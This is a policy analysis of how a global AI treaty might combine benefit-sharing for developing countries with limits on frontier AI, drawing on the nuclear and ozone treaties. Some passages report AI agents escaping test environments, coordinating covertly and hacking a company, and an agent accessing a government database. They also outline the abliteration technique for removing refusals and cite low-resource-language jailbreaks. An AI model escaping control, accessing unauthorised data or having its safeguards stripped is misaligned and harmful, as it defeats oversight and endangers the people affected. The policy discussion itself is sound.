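| Reserved compute | Data-centre operators, to a shared pool | Processor-hours, adjusted for chip speed | Operators for the free part, users for the rest | Cash to buy the missing hours elsewhere |
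| Model access at set prices | Developers, to public bodies in poorer members | Lowest price for a comparable customer | Developers | Refunds, then exclusion from public contracts |
| Technology transfer | Governments, to institutions in poorer members | Licences on publicly funded work | Governments that fund the research | Public finding of non-compliance |
| Payment for training data | Developers, to data owners or a fund | Contract price, or a flat share of revenue | Developers | Damages and loss of the right to use the data |
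| Help with testing and regulation | Better-equipped members, to other regulators | Staff trained, tests and findings shared | The fund | Recipients' own duties start later |

Reserved compute is the closest equivalent to the vaccine clause. A first draft might read:

> Each Party shall require operators of AI data centres above 100 megawatts in its territory to offer the Pool 1 per cent of their processor-hours each quarter, half without charge and half at cost.

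The Pool would get the equivalent of 2,000 processors running continuously from a site with 200,000. If the duty covered ten million processors worldwide, it would supply the equivalent of 100,000 every year, close to the number Guterres's entire fund could rent for one year at $3 an hour each. The supply would grow as companies built more capacity.

The drafters would have to stop operators from offering only their oldest chips or off-peak hours at night. They could count an hour on a slow chip as a fraction of an hour on a fast one, and require operators to give notice before withdrawing capacity. Users in poorer countries would log in remotely, so nobody would need to export chips, though the country hosting the data centre could still cut off those users' access. The Pool could be regional, like the one participants proposed in Bridgetown. The Center on International Cooperation has suggested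 a wider framework that connects regional hubs, shared computing and multilingual datasets with a voluntary trust fund or credits.

If the United States and China stayed out, members could try to bring companies in through contracts instead. For example, a cloud company that wanted government business in India, Brazil and Nigeria could promise the Pool a share of its capacity, wherever its data centres are.

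Setting a price for model access is difficult. Indonesia's formula for medicines, cost plus a margin, would require someone to verify AI developers' costs, which they guard closely. A fixed price would soon be out of date. It would be simpler to guarantee public bodies in poorer member states the lowest price that a developer charges any comparable customer, and access to new models within a set number of months. A single world price can still exclude people, since a year of a $20 monthly subscription costs more than a third of the average annual income in Malawi. Any discount would need rules against resale, because customers in rich countries would want to buy at the lower price.

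Technology transfer will probably stay the weakest clause. According to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025), it was the last point of dispute in the Pandemic Agreement, after more than 24 hours of continuous talks on the final day. Governments settled on promoting transfer "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken. Compulsory transfer had already failed in the seabed talks.

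Article 9 of the Pandemic Agreement is more promising. It requires each member to have a policy on attaching conditions to publicly funded research, and these conditions may include licences for manufacturers in developing countries. Governments also fund a good deal of AI research, so a treaty could require that models, datasets and testing tools developed with public money come with a free licence for public bodies in poorer countries. This would not give those bodies the leading companies' methods, but governments would have to provide only what they control.

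The drafters should treat identifiable collections of training data separately from the open web. A health ministry that holds a million chest X-rays, or a broadcaster with decades of recordings in Wolof, can refuse access until a developer agrees to pay. Either could use a version of the African Group's approach to viruses, in which the data stays where it is and the developer trains on it there under contract. If the developer broke the contract, the owner could stop the access and sue.

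That doesn't work for text that developers copied from the web years ago. They are in a similar position to a company that has downloaded a gene sequence, and the first company to pay into the Cali Fund gave only $1,000, which suggests that a request for money would raise little. A compulsory charge on revenue could raise substantial sums without tracing every page. But it would treat a company that had licensed all its data the same as one that had taken it without asking, unless the drafters allowed a deduction for licences. It would also revive the disputes from the tax convention, because governments would have to agree on where a company earns its revenue.

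*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) gives the Windfall Clause as an example of deliberate sharing. An AI developer promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Developers may accept this more readily than a charge on revenue because it costs them nothing unless they make such profits. For the same reason, it would not help a country that needs computing time now.

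Help with testing and regulation is the easiest duty to write and probably the cheapest to meet. Under the Pandemic Agreement, members agree to try to adopt "regulatory reliance", which means that one country's regulator can use another's work when it approves a medicine. A small country could likewise rely on a foreign institute's tests of an AI model. The effect of training is harder to measure. The United Nations credits a German course for officials with a success rate above 87%, based on graduates who implemented national AI strategies within 18 months, but some of those strategies might have gone ahead without the course. A treaty should count things that a regulator can use, such as shared test results and trained staff who are still in their jobs two years later.

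Poorer members also need a remedy if the support never arrives. Fining governments is rarely practical, but the treaty could postpone a poor country's duty to test or report until it receives the support, which would give richer members a reason to pay.

### Would the transfers be wasted or unnecessary?

Critics of a compute fund can point out that processors are useless without reliable electricity and people who know how to use them. The electricity demand of 850 processors is manageable, at about 1.3 megawatts with cooling, or roughly as much as a thousand American homes. Frequent power cuts and idle equipment are bigger problems. A processor that costs $3 an hour and stands idle four hours out of five costs $15 per useful hour.

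Supporters of the fund mostly accept this objection. The South Centre told the first Global Dialogue that access without the capability to use it "does not amount to inclusion". The United Nations recommends that the least-equipped countries start with a little local computing and rent the rest through the cloud, so cloud providers would have to secure most of the electricity. A treaty could let a country exchange unused processor-hours for training or internet connections. The fund could also pay in stages as a country meets agreed goals, although this might exclude governments too weak to meet the first one. The objection is a good reason not to give every country a data centre, but it doesn't justify refusing remote computing to a university whose researchers are already waiting for it.

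Falling prices are a better argument against some of the duties. The cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped very quickly, and anyone can download an open-weight model without paying its developer. Companies also cut prices without a treaty when a market is large enough. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indian users a free year of its cheaper paid plan, but it has much less reason to do that in a small market such as Malawi.

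Open-weight models still need processors to run, and staff to adapt and check them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports interviews with people in government, business and academia about openly shared AI. Interviewees from developing countries stressed local-language systems for particular fields, while one technical specialist from a developed country saw ownership as the main benefit. A free model gives a country a good start on both, but somebody has to collect the local data and maintain the system. Companies can also stop releasing these models. Cheap and open models therefore weaken the case for set prices and compulsory licences more than the case for shared computing, local data and skills.

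Finally, economists might object that nobody can measure the gains from AI well enough to share them by formula. If a chatbot helps a Kenyan farmer save a crop, most of the gain stays in Kenya, some goes to the customers who buy the maize, and the developer may earn a few cents. A formula based on tracking all these gains would be unworkable.

The drafters don't have to follow it. The airline charge funds medicines without any estimate of what flying contributes to health, and the high seas fund starts from a budget rather than a valuation of microbes. A charge on revenue or a share of processor-hours is equally crude, but an auditor can check either.

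In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) defend the moral claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. They offer five arguments for it but leave open how institutions should put it into practice. One argument is based on human rights. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights already gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, a provision that Latin American delegates championed. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that this argument loses force once people's basic needs are met, and that AI may not yet be necessary to meet those needs in most cases.

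Human rights therefore provide a stronger argument for a guaranteed minimum than for a fixed percentage of the world's AI profits. A minimum is also easier to write into a treaty, because governments only have to agree on what each country should be able to do, such as run a model in its own languages and test the systems its hospitals buy. They could then work out the cost and divide it without calculating what AI is worth.

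## Which limits on frontier AI are proposed, and where do they clash with access?

A treaty that guaranteed every country a minimum of access to AI could undermine that guarantee if its limits on frontier models stopped countries from buying chips or downloading models. Some limits would conflict with access more than others. A country that imports its AI would mostly gain from tests before release and warnings about incidents, but it could lose a good deal from limits on open-weight models and chips.

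In 2026, neither the United States nor China appears to have proposed a binding international limit on what its companies may build, so developing countries may not be able to ask them for access in return for supporting one. The proposals for limits come mostly from other rich countries, such as Finland, Norway and France, and a few governments in the Global South have signed them.

### Do the United States and China want limits?

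On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency, argued that AI makes expert knowledge of hacking and of biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. The Center on International Cooperation explains that, on this reasoning, AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

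Two American chief executives asked the Council for rules that their own government opposes. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding ways for governments to check that others keep their promises. An importing country would give up nothing by accepting the ban, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits the weapons.

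The United States answered that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A year earlier, its representative had told the Council that it rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The day before the 2026 meeting, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

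China replied by rejecting a "quest for digital hegemony" (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, 2026) and called for shared global governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). Beijing does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026). A state leading the treaty drafting could work with that position, but China has been vague about what the oversight would involve.

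*Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), from a conference that China hosted in July, says that leading AI companies "should advance R&D with prudence", add guardrails to their models and deploy them safely, but it specifies no threshold, test or inspector. It also supports open-source AI and stable supply chains, which a Chinese delegate could cite against limits on downloads or chips. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Chinese authorities updated their domestic AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September with a new classification of risks. They have not offered the framework as the basis of a treaty.

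Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington the day after the Council meeting. That morning Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the US Department of Justice. Hours later Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control, though neither leader's statement commits anyone to much.

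Their officials made more progress. According to Roytburg, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. After the summit, Washington announced a channel for such incidents and a bilateral dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

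When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America.

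Kenya and Brazil would get no warnings through a channel between Washington and Beijing. But the two powers' interest in such a channel suggests that they might accept incident reporting as a treaty duty. Nothing in the talks suggests that either would let outsiders decide which models its companies may train.

### China's organisation for sharing AI

China has been much more specific about spreading AI than about limiting it. At the July conference in Shanghai, governments signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed in 2025. Roytburg puts its membership at 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan is a founding member.

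WAICO's stated purpose is to help Global South countries develop AI faster and build their capacity to innovate with, use and govern it. Its founding principles include equality, respect for sovereignty and "consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit". Any country may join. Its purpose does not include capping models or inspecting laboratories, and the principle of sovereignty would make it poorly suited to either.

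Beijing's offer has a fairly clear appeal for poorer countries. According to Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, Beijing offers training and infrastructure without asking for regulation first. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said at the conference that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" and argued that countries must first be able to take part in the AI economy.

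China has so far delivered modest help through the UN. China and Zambia lead a group of states on AI capacity-building. According to Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, the group has held four open meetings and three workshops in China for nearly 200 representatives in two years. That is one or two people for each member of the Group of 77. WAICO could do much more, but it is too new to judge.

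Joining China's efforts doesn't seem to stop a government from supporting limits elsewhere. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, attended the Shanghai conference in July and in September signed an appeal from Finland and Norway to control frontier AI.

### The Finnish-Norwegian appeal

That appeal is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the two countries launched on 21 September. The signatories want:

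- companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks
- governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation
- UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross agreed capability thresholds

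These requests are weaker than the title. The signatories use the word "mandatory" in a request to companies but mention no law that would compel them. Crossing a threshold would lead governments to meet, but the signatories do not say that training would have to stop. They also say that oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, but the only access they specify is to scientific capacity and testing. They do not mention processors or models.

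The launch list has 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories include Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, all members of the Group of 77 (G77), as well as Türkiye and Kazakhstan. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

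The Kenyan and South African signatures matter most for a treaty led from the Global South. Both countries have influence in the African Group, and both accepted testing and verification in the same week that South Africa's foreign minister demanded a larger African role in making the rules. An African draft that included frontier AI would therefore start with some support, but its sponsors would have to persuade Nigeria, which led on tax and did not sign.

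### The Paris Call

President Macron hosted a second appeal, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November, and both governments and companies signed it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Canada's version notes that the text was still open to endorsement, so the other three may have joined later.

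Bahrain and Sierra Leone are the only Global South countries on the longer list. Sierra Leone's president, Julius Maada Bio, called for stronger cooperation on frontier AI security and a greater African voice in governing it (Office of the President of Sierra Leone, *Sierra Leone's President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation*). The companies that signed include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

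The Paris text is longer and more detailed. In its firmest promise, developers commit to have ways of restricting, pausing or shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use. This leaves the power to shut models down with the companies, whereas the prime minister of Barbados wants her own government to have it.

Developers also commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, but they will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository. This may be the most useful clause for a poorer country, because a regulator in Freetown could use the repository without paying for tests of its own.

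On other subjects the signatories promise less. They "recognize the value" of sharing information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments recognise a need for clear legal responsibility when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders, but set no rule on who pays. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks enforcement power and there are no shared limits on risk. A treaty drafter could reuse the headings but would have to write most of the duties.

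### What suppliers can already withhold

How much importers would lose under a treaty limit depends partly on how secure their access is without one. Two events in 2026 suggest that it is not very secure.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this as licensing in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. A hospital in Accra that relied on one of the Anthropic models would have lost it for nineteen days, and Ghana would have had no right to be consulted.

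On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing.

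The draft's exemption for apps would help ordinary users, but a government that wants to run a restricted Chinese model on its own servers, so that nobody can switch it off, might still need Beijing's permission. Exporters must already register the listed technologies in advance, even though the list is still a draft, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

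Even without a treaty, Washington and Beijing can each limit importers' access to AI models alone, for their own reasons and at short notice. A treaty that required a supplier state to give notice and reasons before cutting off a model could leave importers better off, even if it also restricted some models.

### The limits compared

The table covers eight kinds of limit, starting with those that conflict least with access. An "apparent" clash is one that careful drafting could mostly remove.

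| Limit | What an importing country gains | What it may lose | Clash with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | early warning of attacks and faults | staff time | apparent |
| Testing before release | safer models and results it can reuse | some months' delay | apparent |
| Inspection | proof that others comply | privacy for any large data centres it hosts | apparent for most |
| Protection of model weights | fewer stolen models in criminal hands | local hosting of the best models | partial |
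| Capability limits or pacing | time to prepare | earlier use of better models | partial |
| Licensing | a known party that answers for each model | entry for its own developers | partial |
| Limits on open-weight release | fewer models without safeguards | models it can keep and adapt | real |
| Chip export controls | little directly | hardware for its own data centres | real for countries that can afford it |

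### Warnings, tests and inspectors

The case for **incident reporting** rests on two events described by the Center on International Cooperation. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. If an agent entered a health ministry's records in a country with no incident response team, the ministry might never find out unless the developer told it.

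Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, asked the Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. Altman wanted secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings. The drafters would have to specify who receives these warnings. A duty to inform only one's own government, or a partner such as China, would leave most countries unwarned.

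Nuclear safety offers a precedent. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a state that has a nuclear accident to notify any country the accident may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States, China, Russia and India have all joined. An AI version could give a developer's government a fixed time, perhaps 72 hours, to warn every affected country. The main cost to importers would be the staff to receive warnings and act on them, which richer members could fund.

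**Testing before release** could delay a model by weeks or months, but its developer would bear most of the expense. A more serious problem for importing countries is that the tests may not cover how their citizens use the model. At the first Global Dialogue, Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, said that the United States held about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China another 15%. "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence," she said, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. The countries with the most computing power also have more influence over which risks and languages are measured.

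A model can be much less safe in languages with little digital data. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu, Guarani and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but for 79% of them it complied with at least one translation. Testing GPT-4 only in English would have missed this problem. Developers have improved their safeguards since then, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

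Local tests fix this, but if sixty governments each demanded their own, a company might skip the smaller markets. Bogantes Zamora proposed that countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, common incident reports and multilingual evaluation methods before the second Dialogue in May 2027. They could then move towards accepting one another's tests. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, she and Finlay (2026) also call for independent tests against agreed thresholds before companies release new systems, and a trust fund to help poorer countries join the discussions. Costa Rica is a developing country that wants testing for its own benefit, so the idea is harder to dismiss as a rich-country demand.

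A duty to test models would clash with access if it applied to everyone who adapts one. A laboratory that spends $100 million on training can afford a $1 million test, but a Kenyan firm that spends $50,000 adapting the same model to Swahili cannot. The treaty could place the duty on the original developer and require further tests only when someone adds a dangerous capability.

**Inspection** means letting outsiders check that a laboratory or data centre does what its government has declared. Inspectors might count processors, compare electricity use with the records of training runs, and confirm that a tested model is the one the company released. Most developing countries have no facilities large enough to inspect, so they would gain assurance with almost no burden on themselves. Their experts could also serve as inspectors and come home knowing how frontier laboratories work.

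A few Global South states would have to open their own sites to inspection. The United Arab Emirates is building some of the largest data centres outside the United States and China, and India has plans for several. Both might worry that inspectors would learn commercial secrets. The Emirates still signed the Finnish-Norwegian appeal, which mentions verification, but agreed only to explore the idea. Objections to inspection are more likely to come from the countries with the most data centres.

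### Pacing and licences

The effect of a **capability limit** on developing countries would depend on its design. If for two years nobody could train a model more capable than today's best, every country would have to wait for improvements, but anyone below the limit could keep working towards it, and existing models would continue to get cheaper. Indian or Brazilian developers would narrow the gap with the leaders. If instead the present leaders could keep building while everyone else needed special permission, that would be the "gatekeeping" Pakistan warned about, and it would repeat the inequality that kept India out of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

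Even if a two-year pause applied equally to every country, it could do more harm in a country with few doctors, which may gain more from a better diagnostic model than a country with many. Nigeria's enthusiasm for AI in health and farming is consistent with this. The harm also depends on what is holding those uses back. If a clinic lacks electricity, trained staff or a model that works in Hausa, a more capable model will not help it much, and the pause would do less harm than it seems.

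No government has proposed a precise limit of this kind for a treaty. Altman told the Security Council that his company had slowed down before and would do so again, and other executives have called for a slower pace. The Finnish-Norwegian signatories call only for convening governments. The drafters would still have to define the capability, decide who measures it and say when the limit ends.

Under **licensing**, a company needs official permission to train or release a model. Altman came close to describing a licence condition when he said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and control them. Companies would submit this evidence to a regulator, and the choice of regulator matters a great deal to countries that import models. If only Washington can license American models, a developing country has no more control than it had in June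 2026. If an international body issues licences, developers of any nationality can get one by passing the same tests.

Licences would still favour companies that can afford lawyers and evaluators. A high threshold would exempt small developers today, but more of them would cross it as training gets cheaper. The regulator would have to revise the threshold regularly or base fees on company size.

### Weights and chips

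A model's weights are the parameters that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. **Protecting weights** means guarding them against spies, criminals and the model's own escaped agents. Neither the Finnish-Norwegian appeal nor the Paris Call directly mentions weight theft. Countries that import AI benefit from good security because criminals could use a stolen model to attack their banks as easily as anyone else's.

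Rules on where companies may store model weights clash with access. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to most of the world. The Trump administration cancelled it in May, before companies had to comply. A treaty with a similar rule could prevent a developer from hosting its best model in Lagos or Dhaka. Users there could still use the model over the internet, but their data would leave the country and a foreign government could cut the connection. Setting the same security standard for every data centre would be fairer than listing approved countries, although poorer countries would need help to meet it.

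**Limits on open-weight release** create the hardest conflict with access because a company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. This protects a ministry in Senegal from a foreign supplier that later decides to cut it off, but it also means that people can keep using a model that turns out to help with an attack.

Safeguards on open models don't solve this, because users can remove them. The Paris signatories mention one method, abliteration. A programmer gives the model harmful and harmless requests and records its internal activity for each set. The average difference in activity between the two sets reveals a pattern linked to refusing. The programmer then edits the weights to suppress that pattern, and the model mostly stops refusing. This takes little computing compared with training. In the Paris text, developers "acknowledge the risk" of such methods and the importance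 of preserving open models' benefits, but they propose no limit.

Hugging Face gave the Security Council the best example of those benefits. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his team tried to defend itself with closed American models during the July attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The team used an open Chinese model instead, according to Roytburg. A small country's response team could easily face the same problem, because a request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out.

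A narrower rule could restrict the release of a model only if it exceeds a set level of danger in tests, for instance by giving an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon. Developers could give trusted defenders early access to a restricted model and release it more widely once defences had improved. The rule would preserve most current uses, but importers would permanently lose the option of owning the most capable models. It would also require China's agreement, because Chinese companies release many of the best open models and China presents them as a benefit to the Global South.

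**Chip export controls** are already American policy, so a treaty would either regulate them or leave them alone. China has objected to them for years. In 2024 its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that "discriminatory barriers" undermine developing countries' right to use new technologies, according to China Daily (2024). Loosening the controls was among Xi's main requests in September 2026.

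The controls affect some developing countries more than others. The cancelled American rule would also have limited most countries, including India, Brazil and Kenya, to about 50,000 advanced processors each over roughly three years, with some exceptions. The cap mattered to India, whose national AI programme alone already rents out processors on that scale. It would not have affected Malawi, which could not afford anywhere near that many.

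Members could also penalise states outside the treaty by agreeing not to sell them chips. That would put pressure on governments to join, but it would also punish a poor state that had not managed to ratify in time, unless the treaty gave it longer. A rule based on conduct, such as whether a data centre's operator reports its largest training runs, would be easier to defend than one based on a list of friendly countries.

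### Who has more to lose?

Supporters of strong limits argue that developing countries would suffer most from unsafe AI. China made a version of this argument in 2024, when it said that countries excluded from technological progress can become "weak links in global security", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The best evidence for the argument is that these countries struggle to respond when something goes wrong, and most low-income countries have no incident response team.

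In 2022, without advanced AI, criminals used ransomware to disable the tax and customs systems of Costa Rica's finance ministry for weeks, and the president declared a national emergency. Most developing countries are poorer and less well connected than Costa Rica, and would probably find it harder to cope with such an attack. They would probably struggle with a biological attack too. At the end of 2021, a year after Covid-19 vaccines became available, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

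A weakness of the argument is that a country whose tax office uses paper records has less for an AI agent to attack, so the largest financial losses would probably occur in rich countries. But a poor country could lose less and still take longer to recover. Its exposure will also grow as it adopts AI, particularly if it relies on foreign models that nobody has tested in its languages.

The opposing argument is that talk of risk protects the leading companies and countries. Roytburg points out that OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models, and that the extensive testing and verification their chief executives want would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet. Pakistan told the Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Delangue said that control by a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI. The cancelled American rule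 is stronger evidence than any of these statements, because it sorted countries by their relationship with Washington and gave eighteen partners far better terms than everyone else.

This is a good reason to distrust particular rules, but it does not show that the dangers are invented. Bengio, who runs a non-profit laboratory, named concentration of power, catastrophic misuse and loss of control to the Council as three major threats from AI. The attack on Hugging Face also supports both sides. Closed models failed its defenders, but a closed-model company's agents carried out the attack, and independent testers might have found the fault before July.

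A developing country can therefore support duties on the largest developers and still resist those that restrict what everyone else may own. Delangue's company, Hugging Face, took roughly this position when it signed the Paris Call, less than seven weeks after he warned the Council about concentrated control. In the Call, developers promised disclosure and shutdown mechanisms but accepted no limit on open-weight models.

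## Could one agreement hold both benefit-sharing and limits on frontier AI?

Most developing countries have accepted limits on a technology in return for benefits at least twice. They agreed to forgo nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, and to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Nearly every state has joined both treaties, but many governments believe the nuclear powers have broken their side of the NPT bargain. The Montreal Protocol has drawn few such complaints, partly because developing countries received the money they were promised.

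One agreement could therefore include both access to AI and limits on frontier models. It is less certain that the states where frontier developers are based, mainly the United States and China, want other countries to accept limits strongly enough to provide that access in return.

### The nuclear bargain

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology. In Article VI, all members also committed to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

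The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines the duties of non-nuclear states more precisely than those of nuclear powers. Article VI, which requires negotiations on disarmament, sets no deadline or number of warheads and provides for no inspections. The IAEA can report a non-nuclear state that hides enriched uranium, but nobody is responsible for reporting a nuclear power that doesn't negotiate.

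The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the negotiations must lead to disarmament, and in 2000 the five recognised nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, according to InDepthNews. Since then they have kept modernising their arsenals, and in February 2026 the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired without a replacement, according to BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?*.

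The latest review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed text. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. But Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five nuclear powers, which agree on little else, had already worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The last version asked them only for "constructive dialogue". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said afterwards that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their side of the treaty regardless (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026).

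Non-nuclear states can do little in response because they gave up their best leverage in 1995. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which members had to decide whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely in exchange for political commitments on disarmament. The early drafts in May 2026 still included the principle that indefinite extension does not mean indefinite possession of the weapons, but the final draft omitted it.

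The treaty's defenders can point to its results. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls this record impressive by historical standards. The world's stockpile has also shrunk by more than four fifths since 1986, though mostly through decisions in Washington and Moscow. Non-nuclear states did get something valuable, since most of their neighbours have no bomb either, but they provided this benefit to each other without the nuclear powers giving anything up.

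Help with peaceful nuclear technology has been modest. The IAEA's main fund for it receives roughly €100 million a year in voluntary contributions. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to supply India, which had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a country could get the benefit without accepting the treaty's limits.

### The ozone bargain

The Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-depleting chemicals, gave developing countries that used little of them ten extra years to make each cut. China and India stayed out at first. Both expected to make many more refrigerators and wanted richer countries to pay for the switch to safer coolants. In 1990 governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, and both countries joined the protocol within two years.

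The fund pays the extra cost of complying. For example, if a factory needs new equipment to use a different coolant, the fund pays for the conversion but not for the factory. Seven developed and seven developing countries run the fund. When they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can control the money alone.

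Two other rules made the bargain hard to break. A developing country that did not get enough money or technology could notify the protocol's secretariat, and the other members could not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to consider the problem. The protocol also banned trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, which made staying out expensive.

The Multilateral Fund's published budgets rose from $160 million for 1991–1993 to $965 million for 2024–2026. They add up to about $6.2 billion, although the total may count some unspent money twice. Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which serves the Montreal Protocol's members.

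In 2016 governments added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the Montreal Protocol. These replacement coolants spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. By then the protocol's fund had approved $174.5 million for reduction plans in 91 countries, an average of less than $2 million each.

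Even this fund depends on donors agreeing on a new budget every three years. An expert panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027–2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The United States had argued that the previous budget was too high, according to the campaign group EIA. In November 2026 governments settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The secretariat considers this adequate, but many delegates said it did not reflect what countries needed, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

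### What carries over to AI?

Negotiators could copy most of the ozone treaty's mechanisms, including extra time for developing countries, shared control of the fund and protection for countries that get no support. An AI fund could pay for poorer countries' regulators, testing staff and data-centre security, all of which an auditor can price.

However, the Multilateral Fund covered the cost of complying with a restriction, while the Group of 77 wants help to develop an AI industry. An AI fund that strictly followed the ozone model would pay for a safety inspector in Accra but not for processors at a Ghanaian university.

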